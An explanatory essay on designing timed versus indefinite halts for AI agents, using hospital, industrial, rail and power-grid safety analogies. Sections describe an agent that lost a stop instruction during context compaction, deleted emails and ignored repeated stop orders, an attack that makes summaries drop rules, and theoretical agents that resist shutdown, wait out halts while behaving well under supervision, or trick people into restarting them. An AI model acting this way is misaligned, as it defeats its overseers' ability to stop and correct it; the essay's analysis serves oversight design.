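The work took between 33 and 67 hours in total, which is very little for 52 renewals of that kind. The hospitals also taught doctors to use an existing 90-day order for drugs taken long-term to prevent infection. For one such drug, missed doses fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. Dutcher and colleagues had no comparison group. They also counted every gap in treatment as accidental, so the true figures for accidental gaps are probably lower.

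The pharmacists checked drug orders that had already expired, and with most drugs a short delay does limited harm. But a refund agent can pay many people twice in an hour, so someone would have to check a halt before it expires.

Expiry can also work without warning. *Stop in Time*, a review of antibiotic use in newborns, describes a hospital programme in which antibiotics started at birth ended automatically, without alerting doctors. Babies received fewer antibiotics, and the review reports no associated rise in adverse events. But early infection is uncommon in newborns, so most of the babies on precautionary antibiotics weren't infected, and ending treatment was usually right. A silent timer at the shop would work only if lifting the halt were usually right too.

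"Automatic stop" can mean opposite things even within one hospital. At Floyd, a US hospital, one policy describes all automatic stops as "soft", so the drug continues whether or not the doctor acts. Under another policy, the drug order ends on the stop date, and the doctor gets an alert 48 hours earlier. A nurse would need to know which policy applied before relying on the term, just as a reader of the shop's screen would need to know what "paused" meant.

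### Restraint orders lapse within hours

Holding or tying down a violent patient, or locking the patient in a room, is the closest thing in a hospital to halting someone. Under the US rule, in eCFR's *§ 482.13 Condition of participation*, an order to do this expires even if staff forget it. The order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two hours for a patient aged 9 to 17, and one hour for a younger child. Staff can renew it within those limits for up to 24 hours. After that, a doctor or other authorised practitioner must see and assess the patient before writing a new order.

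The expiry time on a restraint order is only a backstop. A trained clinician must see the patient face to face within an hour of the start and evaluate whether to continue. Staff must also end the restraint as early as possible, so a four-hour order should end after 40 minutes if the restraint is no longer needed. They can't write a standing order to use whenever they see fit. Timed halts on agents rarely come with a duty to review them and end them early. Adding one would be useful, because people who set a timer otherwise tend to treat it as the planned length of the stop.

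The limits are so short because restraint itself hurts people. Hospitals must report deaths in restraint to the government, and the rule bans restraint as a punishment or for the staff's convenience. For a patient who isn't violent, who may be restrained only to keep a tube in place, eCFR leaves the renewal interval to hospital policy. A short limit suits an intervention that does serious harm while it lasts, on a patient whom staff are watching when it ends. Halting the refund agent over a weekend doesn't do that kind of harm, and no staff are watching the agent when the halt ends.

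### When people forget that a safeguard is off

The worst cases of forgetting involve protection that someone removed temporarily. On July 6, 1988, a day crew on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea took a safety valve off a pump for testing and covered the opening with a metal plate. They hadn't put the valve back by evening. When the other pump failed that night, the night crew, who didn't know the valve was missing, tried to start the first one. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that the attempt to start the pump without its valve was the likely cause of the leak, and criticised how the crews handed over information about unfinished work.

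The pump was under a halt of sorts, and the night crew released it without knowing why it was there. The paperwork existed, but they didn't have it at hand. A timer on the halt would have made things worse, since the pump was dangerous as long as the valve was off. The valve's removal needed a time limit, or at least an alarm.

Something similar could happen at the shop. To clear a backlog, a developer switches off the check that compares each refund with earlier payments, then forgets to switch it back on that afternoon as planned. The agent keeps running without it, and nobody notices because everything looks normal. A timer that switches the check back on does almost no harm if it acts too early, so temporary exceptions to a safeguard should usually expire, even where a halt shouldn't.

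### How far the hospital evidence goes

The hospital figures don't show how long a company should halt an agent, or how often a timed halt would end too soon. Patients often recover, so the need for a catheter or a drug tends to fade with time, but a bug in a refund agent doesn't go away on its own. Staff also see their patients every day and can put a catheter back, whereas an agent may restart at night with nobody watching and take thousands of actions before morning. An agent could also act differently because its halt is about to expire, which a catheter can't do.

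The hospital studies support a narrower claim that people lose track of interventions they can't easily see, even when their job is to know about them. A paused program is not obviously easier to remember than a tube in a patient's body.

These studies don't measure whether people are slower to use a stop that is hard to lift. If workers expect an indefinite halt to take a week of meetings to lift, they may let an agent they have doubts about keep running. A timer could then lead to more and earlier halts. The closest finding is about ending an intervention rather than starting one. In *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators*, intensive-care nurses in Saudi Arabia described waiting for a doctor's approval before removing a catheter, even where the protocol let them decide, because they wanted to avoid conflict. A rule that lets any worker release a halt may likewise change little if everyone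 still waits for the manager.

### When the agent forgets

In the cases so far, people forgot, and mostly this left a halt in force for too long. An agent can also lose an instruction to stop, and then it keeps going.

An agent can lose a halt that exists only as a text instruction. A language model works from its context, the text it receives with each request, which includes the user's instructions and a record of what the agent has done. When a long task fills the context to its maximum size, many harnesses have a model summarize the older text, then replace that text with the summary, a step called compaction. If the summary leaves out "don't pay anyone until I tell you to", the model no longer has that instruction.

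Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to look through an email inbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

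Yue's screenshot of the conversation shows messages sent from a phone to stop the agent. At 6:01 p.m. Yue wrote "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and a minute after that "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, so Yue had to run to the computer that hosted it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and end the program there.

The accounts differ on how much was lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails and attributes the whole account to Yue. One command in the screenshot targeted everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a list of emails to keep, so "entire" looks like an exaggeration. The diagnosis also comes from Yue. It's plausible, since compaction can explain why the agent didn't ask first, but it doesn't explain why three new messages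 sent after the deleting had begun had no effect. Either the harness didn't pass them to the model in time or the model didn't act on them.

Experiments since then have reproduced the first half. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether summaries of chats, tool use and long research jobs keep side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task. In one example, the summary dropped the rule about approval and restated the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), summaries in this test kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

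*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a lower rate of loss, which suggests that the rate depends on the test. About one of three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. More worryingly, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. Summaries written to help finish a job tend to keep the description of the job and omit the limits on it, including instructions to stop.

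*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes rules that a summary deletes during compaction from rules that are still in the context but that the model follows less and less as the conversation grows. It also describes an attack in which someone plants text that makes the summary more likely to omit a rule. OpenAI found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (long runs), and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. OpenAI gave no figures and didn't say which kind of forgetting it had seen.

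A partial remedy is to copy the user's constraints out of the conversation and add them back after every compaction. In the test where summaries kept 17% of the constraints, this preserved most of them. It's well worth doing for an instruction such as "ask before deleting", which only the model can apply. It isn't enough for a halt, because the model still has to obey the text, and the OpenClaw agent carried on despite three recent orders to stop.

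If the shop worker types "no refunds until Monday" into the agent's chat, a weekend of complaints could push that instruction out of the model's context, and the agent would start issuing refunds again even though nobody had lifted the halt. Withdrawing the agent's access to the payment service would block refunds even if the instruction were lost. The reason for the halt, the name of the person who set it and any review date also belong outside the model, where the manager will see them on Monday.

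## Could an agent wait out a timed halt?

A halt that other software enforces still holds if a summary leaves it out. But a timed halt has an end date, which the agent may find in its notes or in the shop's messages. An employee suspended for a week can stay at home, change nothing and come back with the same intentions. Whether an AI agent can wait out a halt in a similar way depends on what is left of the agent during the halt.

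### What waiting requires

A language model runs no computation between requests, so it can't think about the halt or track how long it lasts. When the harness calls it again, the model starts from whatever text it receives. A plan made before the halt survives only if something outside the model has stored it.

The most obvious way for a plan to outlast a halt is through saved state. If the refund agent's notes file contains the line "retry failed payments when access returns", the model will read that line when it resumes and will probably act on it. A scheduled job on a server that the halt doesn't reach can run while the agent is still halted. Another running copy of the agent can also keep working, and may leave messages where the halted copy will find them.

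The model's tendencies survive a halt too, because a halt doesn't change its weights. If training left the model with a tendency to take a shortcut whenever a payment fails, it will still take the shortcut after the halt, even if someone has wiped its notes and it has no memory or plan to act on.

The shop can wipe the notes (after saving a copy for whoever is investigating the bug), cancel scheduled jobs and search for other copies of the agent. To deal with the disposition, someone has to retrain or replace the model, change its instructions or take away the tool it misuses. A timer that ends the halt doesn't do any of these things.

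### Repeating a fault, biding time and avoiding the halt

The agent could issue the double refunds without intending to. The usual cause is probably a bug, in which case it makes no difference whether the agent knew when the halt would expire.

An agent can wait out a halt only if part of it is still running. Suppose the shop cuts off the payment service for 24 hours but lets the agent keep drafting decisions for staff to check. If the agent can read that payments return on Saturday evening, a model disposed to act differently without supervision could simply draft carefully until then. Staff couldn't distinguish it from a sound agent by its drafts. Keeping the date out of the text the agent reads helps a little, but continuing to check its decisions after payments return helps more.

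An agent that is off can still influence its release through the work it leaves behind. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers keeping an AI sealed off, shutting it down and only then reading its work. The AI might design that work to trick people into turning it back on outside the sealed environment.

An agent might also try to avoid the halt altogether. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, although Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this evidence is too limited to show that models would do so when continuing would lead to catastrophe. A timer matters here because the length of a halt affects how much an agent would gain by avoiding it.

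### What a halt costs the agent

The numbers in this part are the author's own calculations. Like most of the theory, they are based on an agent that picks whichever option scores best by its own goal. Saying that such an agent "prefers" an option means only that the agent would pick it.

Let V be the value to the agent of finishing its task now, and let d be the share of that value left if it finishes an hour later. A timed halt of T hours leaves the agent with d^T × V. For an indefinite halt, let q be the chance that someone lifts it in any given hour. The agent's expected value, summed over every hour in which the release might come, is then V × qd / (1 − (1 − q)d).

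If V = 100, d = 0.999, T = 24 and q = 0.001, the timed halt leaves the agent with about 97.6, a loss of 2.4. The indefinite halt leaves it with about 50, a loss of 50. If the effort and risk of avoiding a halt amounted to a loss of 5, the agent would avoid the indefinite halt but accept the timed one.

Most of that gap exists because the timed halt lasts a day, while an hourly release chance of one in a thousand makes the indefinite halt last 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks. If the chance were one in 24, so that the indefinite halt also lasted a day on average, the agent would lose about 2.3, slightly less than under the timer. A fixed end date therefore helps the agent only by keeping the halt short. An indefinite halt gives the agent much more reason to resist than a timer does if people tend to forget it, but hardly more if somebody reliably reviews it within a day or two.

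The formula leaves out deadlines. If the task is worthless after Saturday noon, an agent halted for 24 hours starting Friday evening loses all 100.

A timed halt therefore gives the agent less reason to resist, but when the halt ends, the agent still has 97.6 to gain and pursues it in the same way. A timed halt also gives the agent less reason to behave well before any halt. If a forbidden shortcut is worth 5 to the agent and the penalty is a day's halt, the agent still gains 2.6 by taking the shortcut.

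### Inspection at release

Now suppose someone inspects the agent before it restarts. If the agent has a hidden fault or aim, the inspector finds it nine times in ten, and the shop then repairs the agent so that it no longer pursues the old goal. A repaired agent is worth nothing by the standard of that goal.

| How the halt ends | What a faulty agent keeps (out of 100) | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
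| After 24 hours, no inspection | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| When someone lifts it (1 in 1,000 per hour), no inspection | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| After 24 hours, with inspection | 9.8 | 90.2 |
| When someone lifts it, with inspection | 5.0 | 95.0 |

Inspection reverses both effects of the timer. It gives the faulty agent a strong reason to resist, and what happens after the halt is usually different because the shop has repaired the agent nine times in ten. Inspection also reduces the difference between a timer and an indefinite halt, for the agent, from almost 48 points to fewer than five.

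A sound agent loses much less, about 7 under the 24-hour rule if the inspection wrongly fails it one time in twenty. So the agents with reason to resist are mainly those with faults the inspection could find. That drawback is worth accepting, provided the shop enforces the halt somewhere the agent can't reach.

The inspector must also be able to keep the agent halted. If a timer restarts the agent whether or not the inspector approves, as the timeout in the Pause operation does, an unfinished inspection has the same result as a pass. An agent that left confusing logs would then benefit, because the logs could delay the inspection until the timer ran out.

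### Learners that ignore interruptions

Some agents can learn to avoid halts without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns from rewards. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and people shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward for the trip. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

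Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its own choices, after many interruptions, still approach the ones that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether a learner has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, values a step as r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. An interruption may force the learner to do something else, but it doesn't change which action would have been best. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action the learner actually takes next, so forced actions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use the action the learner's own policy would have picked.

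Their proof for these two methods applies only if there is a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and the robot never stops trying all its actions. Interruptions therefore can't be certain at the start, though their probability may approach certainty over time.

A robot like this wouldn't wait out a timer, because it learns to act as though no halt were coming. But the theorem covers what an agent learns from being interrupted, not what it reads about the timer in its notes, and the model inside a deployed agent usually isn't learning from its work. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which include those companies commonly use to train language models by reward, can easily have the same property.

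"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats scheduled interruptions as a separate problem. If people stop a robot for an hour every night at 2 a.m., or announce a stop and its length in advance, they want the robot to put its work in order first. The paper says this "may require a completely different solution". Timed halts on agents raise the same difficulty. The refund agent should know enough about a planned halt to avoid leaving a payment half made, but that knowledge could also help it plan around the halt.

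### Deferring to a person or to a clock

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot tries to do what is valuable for a person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good or bad and blocks it only if it is bad, letting them decide is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

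The result depends on the link between the person's decision and the value of the action. If the decision were random, deferring could never beat the better of acting and switching off. A timer's expiry is also unrelated to the action's value. With d = 0.999, a robot that waits 24 hours for a timer receives its average payoff of 2 one day late, which makes it worth 1.95. Waiting 24 hours for a competent inspector is worth about 5.9. Inspection therefore gives this robot more reason than a timer does to accept a halt, but it gives an agent with a fixed goal of its own more reason to resist.

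When a sensible person presses the switch, the robot also learns that the action was probably bad, and that is still true after the timer runs out. Such a robot would still avoid the action after its release, but only if its saved state records that someone halted it and why. If the harness only restores Friday's conversation, the model may have no record of the halt.

The game has only one round, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about value. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. The person must also be fairly reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Later work has extended the approach without adding time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*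 (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of this kind of game, but its shutdown variable is either 0 or 1 and doesn't represent how long a shutdown lasts.

### Patience

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, examines what follows from general conditions on an agent's preferences, without assuming that the agent serves anyone. Under six such conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers the press will try to cause it.

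A second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. For example, an agent might rank short runs by how many facts it discovers, from 0 to 5, and rank long runs the same way. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare any two runs and its rankings are consistent, it can be neutral between the short and long run in at most six of those pairs. In at least 30, it has a reason to make its run longer or shorter.

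According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown, and an agent needs patience for most useful work. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now would also give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101.

Shutdown is final in these theorems, and a pause changes the result. If the 101 facts will still be there afterwards, a patient agent can take its 50 now, wait out the pause and collect the rest. The earlier formula also shows that patience reduces the loss from a 24-hour halt, which is 92 when d is 0.9, 2.4 when d is 0.999 and 0.2 when d is 0.9999. Thornley considers making agents impatient as a possible remedy for resistance to shutdown, though it would make them less useful. Impatient agents would also lose the most from a day's halt. However, patience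 has a drawback under a timer, because a patient agent also loses little by behaving well until the timer ends.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. They would still prefer some runs to others of the same length, so they could do useful work, but they wouldn't sacrifice anything to delay a shutdown. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal. Under that definition, being disabled in any other way doesn't change the length of the run, so the agent can still take care to avoid it. For example, a litter-collecting robot should still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road.

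That definition may not cover a temporary pause. Suppose an agent earns 1 at each of four steps, then receives the shutdown signal. If someone pauses it for the second and third steps by cutting off its tools, it earns 2. If it can avoid the pause by giving up its first step, it earns 3. Both runs have the same length, so the agent avoids the pause. (The example is the author's, modelled on the robot in traffic.) Training an agent to accept a final shutdown therefore wouldn't necessarily make it accept a temporary pause.

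Thornley acknowledges that these agents would be reckless. One that cares only about its user's bank balance would steal $2 rather than earn $1, even if the theft made an early shutdown almost certain and so probably cost the user a further $100. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. That works if they retrain it before it restarts, but if a timer restarted the agent without retraining, it would steal again.

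Thorstad objects to both the remedy and the theorems. In a small grid game, an ordinary learner presses a button that extends the game so that it can collect both coins, while an agent trained to be neutral about the game's length presses it only some of the time and collects fewer coins. Thorstad also argues that a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares about people may prefer shutdown once they ask. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something foul but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorems to catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about a refund agent that cares somewhat about its instructions and has a strong habit of finishing its task.

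### Do models have a discount rate?

The factor d represents a consistent attitude to delay, which current models may not have. Researchers usually test for it by offering a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) did this with amounts of up to about $85. Most of the models, including several trained to reason at length, didn't show the expected pattern of choosing to wait more often when the extra reward for waiting was larger.

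*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) records a model choosing between 20 cents in four weeks and progressively smaller amounts in one week. The model took the earlier money at 17 cents but chose to wait at 16. Taken at face value, these choices put d between 0.9996 and 0.9997 per hour, which means the agent in the earlier calculation would lose about 1 from a 24-hour halt. But the model described its switch as a common pattern in how people weigh time against value, so it may have been reproducing what it had read about human choices.

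*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) suggests that AI agents may need different discount functions from people, and that researchers should check whether a model's preferences are stable across contexts. A model's answers to questions about cents may be a poor guide to what it does halfway through a task. The calculation therefore illustrates the incentives but shouldn't be used to decide how long a halt lasts.

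### An agent whose goal is to be off

Conitzer takes the opposite approach to resistance, making shutdown the AI's main goal and the useful task its second. The AI starts inside a deliberately weak sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside it and a much stronger sandbox around both. If the AI can't get out, it does the task. If it has a worrying ability, such as unrestricted access to the web, it uses that ability to reach the button and switch itself off.

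Conitzer gives an informal proof that people would then never create a dangerous AI, based on four assumptions. The first is that below every dangerous set of abilities there is a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. The second is that developers test an AI at that weaker level before they try anything stronger. The third is that this AI presses the button immediately, and the fourth is that the developers then stop building stronger systems. Conitzer considers these assumptions strong, and spells them out partly to show where the scheme could fail.

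Restarting the AI on a timer would undermine the failsafe. Conitzer asks whether people would turn the system back on with a button that is slightly harder to reach. Doing so immediately would make the failsafe pointless, though it might make sense once they had studied the event and learned enough to be comfortable continuing. A timer would restart the AI whether or not they had done that. It would also give an AI that aims to be off a reason to prevent the restart, if it expected one. Conitzer similarly worries that an AI might launch other systems into the world to make sure its own shutdown had succeeded.

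### Does a promised end make a halt easier to accept?

The argument for promising an end to the halt follows from the first calculation. An agent that expects to be back at work tomorrow has little to gain from resisting the halt, while one that may be off for weeks has more. If people promised an end date and kept to it, they could stop capable agents more often and with less trouble.

The agent has to believe the promise, though. If it expects the shop to renew the halt half the time, it loses 4.6 instead of 2.4, and if it expects renewal nine times in ten, it loses about 20. A shop should intend to renew the halt whenever it finds a bug, but then it can't also promise a firm end date.

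A more basic objection is that the agent accepts the timed halt because the halt doesn't threaten its work, so if that work is the problem, the shop has agreed in advance to let it continue. A short time limit could mislead even a well-meaning agent. Thorstad suggests that people could tell an agent how serious their concern is, and an agent might reasonably take "24 hours" to mean that the concern isn't very serious.

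The shop also doesn't need the agent's consent if it can cut off access to the payment service. A promise would matter if the agent could get around every control the shop has, but nobody should let a halt on such an agent expire on its own.

The shop could instead promise to replay Friday's refunds by noon on Monday and restart the agent if it passes. Under the earlier assumptions, a sound agent would then lose about 11 of its 100, and a faulty one about 91.

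## Why do stopped machines usually stay stopped until someone clears them?

When someone presses the emergency stop button on a factory machine, the machine stays off until a person has dealt with whatever went wrong, and no timer restarts it. If a worker's sleeve catches in the rollers, the worker may be free ten minutes later or may still be caught while others try to cut the sleeve, and most machines have no sensor that could detect which is true.

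### A button that latches

Restarting a machine after an emergency stop takes at least two actions. Pressing the stop button halts the dangerous motion, and a catch then holds the button in, which engineers call latching. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard known as ISO 13850, requires the stop to hold until a person deliberately resets it, usually by twisting the button or pulling it out. Until then, the start control does nothing. Resetting the button only makes the start control work again, and someone has to press that separately to restart the machine.

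IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on electrical equipment, lets an emergency stop either cut the power at once or use it to brake the machine first, depending on the machine. Braking first suits a heavy saw blade, which might otherwise keep spinning for a minute.

The reset and the start are separate because the person at the button may not be able to see the whole machine. Under the European Union's machinery rules, whoever starts a machine must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone. If the layout makes that impossible, the controls must block the start while anyone is there, or at least give a warning and enough time to get clear. The machine also must not start unexpectedly when power returns after an outage.

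Suppose the shop's refund agent has a "resume" button that lifts the pause and immediately starts the agent on Friday's queue. A factory keeps those two steps separate. If the shop did the same, the manager could lift the pause and check which refunds the agent is about to pay before starting it.

A machine's manual must also tell users to look for the reason for the stop before they release the button, according to a clause of the ISO standard quoted by IDEC, which makes emergency switches. This makes release conditional on paper, but anybody can twist the button out without inspecting anything, and IDEC points out that the standard doesn't require any protection against an unintended reset. The standard now advises against buttons that need a key to release them, because a key left in the button can injure the hand of the next person who hits it. IDEC suggests padlocks instead, which each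 worker can add once the button is in.

Pressing the button should be much easier than releasing it. The ISO standard calls for a design in which nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing. People still hesitate. Perez describes a man whose shirt tightened around his throat after he fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. Latching probably adds a little to such hesitation because someone has to come and restart the machine, though on a factory floor that may take only a few minutes.

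The EU rules do allow a machine in automatic mode to restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. For example, a conveyor could stop when boxes pile up at the far end and start again when they clear. But releasing an emergency stop must never restart the machine.

### Locks that belong to one person

An emergency stop button is poor protection for someone working inside a machine, because a colleague can reset it. Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop doesn't count as a measure against unexpected start-up.

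In October 2012, a worker at a Bumble Bee tuna plant in California loaded an industrial pressure cooker with cans and started it, thinking that a colleague, Jose Melena, was in the bathroom. Melena was inside the cooker and died. Prosecutors charged the company with safety violations, including the lack of a proper procedure for keeping equipment off while someone worked on it, and in 2015 Bumble Bee agreed to pay $6 million. As on Piper Alpha, the equipment was started by a person who didn't know why it had to stay off, rather than by a fault or a timer.

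US factories have to prevent this with a procedure called lockout, set out in OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019). OSHA is the US workplace-safety agency. Before a repair, a trained worker goes through these steps:

1. The worker finds out what kinds of energy drive the machine and how to control them, and warns the people who use it.
2. The worker shuts the machine down in the normal way.
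3. The worker cuts it off from its energy with a device that physically blocks the supply, such as a circuit breaker or a valve. A push button doesn't qualify, because it only sends a signal to the controls.
4. The worker fastens a lock to that device. The lock has to show who put it there.
5. The worker releases any energy still stored in the machine, such as pressure in a pipe or tension in a spring.
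6. The worker checks that the machine really is dead, typically by trying to start it.

If five people work on the machine, each adds a lock, and nobody can restore the power until the last lock is off.

NOAA's *Control of Hazardous Energy*, a training page from the US ocean and weather agency, lists the sequence for restarting a machine. Workers check that the machine is intact and free of stray tools, make sure everyone is clear, remove the locks, and tell the people affected before anyone starts it.

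Normally, only the person who attached a lock may remove it. If that person has gone home, the employer can have it removed, but only by following a written procedure that its staff have been trained to use. A supervisor must verify that the worker isn't on the site and make every reasonable effort to tell them the lock is off. The supervisor must also make sure they know before they start work again. When shifts change, the outgoing and incoming workers must hand over the protection so that the machine is never left unlocked.

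Locks don't expire, so a lock can outlast its purpose. OSHA's required yearly inspection checks whether staff follow the procedure, not whether old locks are still on machines. But a forgotten lock has a name on it, so people know whom to ask. If the shop's pause had worked this way, the manager who found the agent stopped on Monday would have had to phone the sick worker before restarting it, and would probably have heard about the double payments.

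Some older equipment can't take a lock, so workers attach a warning tag instead. OSHA requires training on the limits of tags, which "may evoke a false sense of security" because they don't physically keep the equipment off. A message asking colleagues not to restart the refund agent has the same weakness as a tag, while withdrawing the agent's access to the payment service is closer to a lock.

The case for personal locks is weaker at the shop in one respect, because a manager who overrides the worker's pause on the refund agent risks money rather than the worker's life. The shop could therefore reasonably let several people release the pause, as long as each can see why it was set.

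### The halt that leaked away at Lac-Mégantic

A halt can also end when whatever holds it in place runs out. On July 5, 2013, an engineer working alone parked a freight train for the night on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. Its 72 tank cars held 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs what happened next.

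Two kinds of brake held the train. A person sets a hand brake by tightening a wheel, and it stays on until someone loosens it. The locomotives also had air brakes, which need pressure. Air leaks out constantly, and a compressor replaces it as long as the engine is running. The engineer set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars, left the air brakes on, and kept one engine running. Railway rules required a test of whether the hand brakes could hold the train alone, but the engineer tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on.

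That engine caught fire shortly after the engineer had left for a hotel. Firefighters shut it down at 11:58 p.m., following the railway's instructions, which also stopped the compressor. The railway had sent a track foreman, who had no background in running locomotives. Everyone left, and the pressure began to fall by about one pound per square inch per minute.

The investigators estimated that holding the train on that slope took 146,700 pounds of force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds and the air brakes, at full pressure, another 215,500, so at midnight the brakes had more than enough force to hold the train. By 12:58 a.m. the air brakes were down to about 97,400 pounds. The total was then 146,000 pounds, slightly less than needed, and the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the middle of Lac-Mégantic at about 1:15. The oil burned and exploded, and 47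 people died.

Shutting down the engine had, in effect, limited the halt to one hour, and nobody there realised it. The railway's own rules forbade relying on air brakes and required at least nine hand brakes, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* puts the number needed at 17 to 26, depending on how hard the person applied them.

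Several backups could have caught the failure. The brakes on the tank cars come on by themselves when air pressure drops, but this leak was too slow to trigger them. Two of the other locomotives had equipment that restarts the engine when pressure gets low, but the engineer had disabled it by shutting those locomotives down manually. The vigilance device, which normally brakes a train when the driver stops responding, drew its power directly from the battery, so it didn't react when the firefighters switched off the breakers. About an hour and a half after the derailment, some of the locomotives, which had stopped on a slope beyond the town, rolled back towards it because their brakes had lost air too.

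Halts on agents can fail in a similar way. Suppose the shop blocks refunds with a program that rejects the agent's payment requests. If the program keeps its list of blocks only in memory, restarting the server erases the list and refunds go through again. Cancelling the agent's password at the payment service is more like a hand brake, since it holds even when every computer at the shop is off. The shop should also test each block separately. If the pause button is on during the test, a rejected refund doesn't show that the block at the payment service works.

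### Power lines that switch themselves back on

Electricity companies let some stops end on a timer because the stop itself often removes the fault. When lightning strikes an overhead line or a branch brushes against it, current can jump through the air in an arc, which lasts as long as the power feeds it. If the power goes off for a second or so, the arc goes out, the air insulates again, and the line is fit for use. Engineers commonly estimate that 70 to 90% of faults on overhead lines are temporary in this way.

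A recloser is a switch that takes advantage of this. It opens within a fraction of a second when it detects a fault, waits from under a second to several seconds, and closes again. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again and usually waits longer before the next attempt. After a set number of failed attempts, often three, it locks out and the line stays dead until a crew has found the cause.

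Take 100 faults, of which 80 are temporary and clear at the first attempt. Reclosing spares customers 80 long outages. In the other 20 cases a tree is lying on the wire or the wire is on the ground, and three attempts each put power back into a live fault 60 times. If a long outage costs $10,000, reclosing saves $800,000. On a wet day, the chance that any one of those 60 attempts starts a serious fire might be one in a million. If such a fire costs $100 million, the expected loss is $6,000. On a hot, windy day the chance might be one in a thousand, and the expected loss rises to $6 million. (The costs and fire risks are invented, to show how the balance shifts.)

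The faults and the share that clear without repair are the same on both days, but a failed restart can do more harm on one than on the other. After the Black Saturday bushfires of February 2009, which killed 173 people in the Australian state of Victoria, a royal commission recommended disabling automatic reclosing on rural single-wire lines for the six riskiest weeks of each fire season. For larger 22,000-volt lines, it recommended only one attempt on days of total fire ban. In the example above, a single attempt would still restore power after all 80 temporary faults but would cut the dangerous attempts from 60 to 20. Californian utilities also switch off reclosing in high-risk areas during fire season.

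Crews who work on or near a live line turn off its recloser, the device that automatically restores power after a trip. If the power has tripped because a worker touched the wire, turning it back on could kill them.

### A software breaker, minute by minute

Programmers borrowed the idea of a circuit breaker for programs that depend on other services. The software version sits between the program and the service, and its three states take their names from electrical switches. It lets requests through when closed, rejects them immediately when open, and lets a few through as a test when half-open.

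Suppose the shop puts one between the refund agent and the payment service. It opens when 10 of the last 20 requests have failed, waits 60 seconds, and then allows up to five test requests. One failure reopens it, and five successes close it.

| Time | State | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2:01:10 | Closed | The payment service goes down and requests begin to fail |
| 2:01:40 | Open | The tenth failure trips the breaker, which now rejects every request |
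| 2:02:40 | Half-open | The first test request fails, so the breaker opens for another minute |
| 2:03:20 | Open | The payment service recovers, but no requests reach it yet |
| 2:03:40 | Half-open | Five test requests go through, one after another |
| 2:03:45 | Closed | Refunds continue as normal |

The wrong guess at 2:02:40 caused one failed request, and the agent stayed cut off for about 25 seconds longer than necessary, but nobody had to come in. The wait may also help the payment service recover, because a service that has failed from overload often can't catch up while thousands of programs keep retrying.

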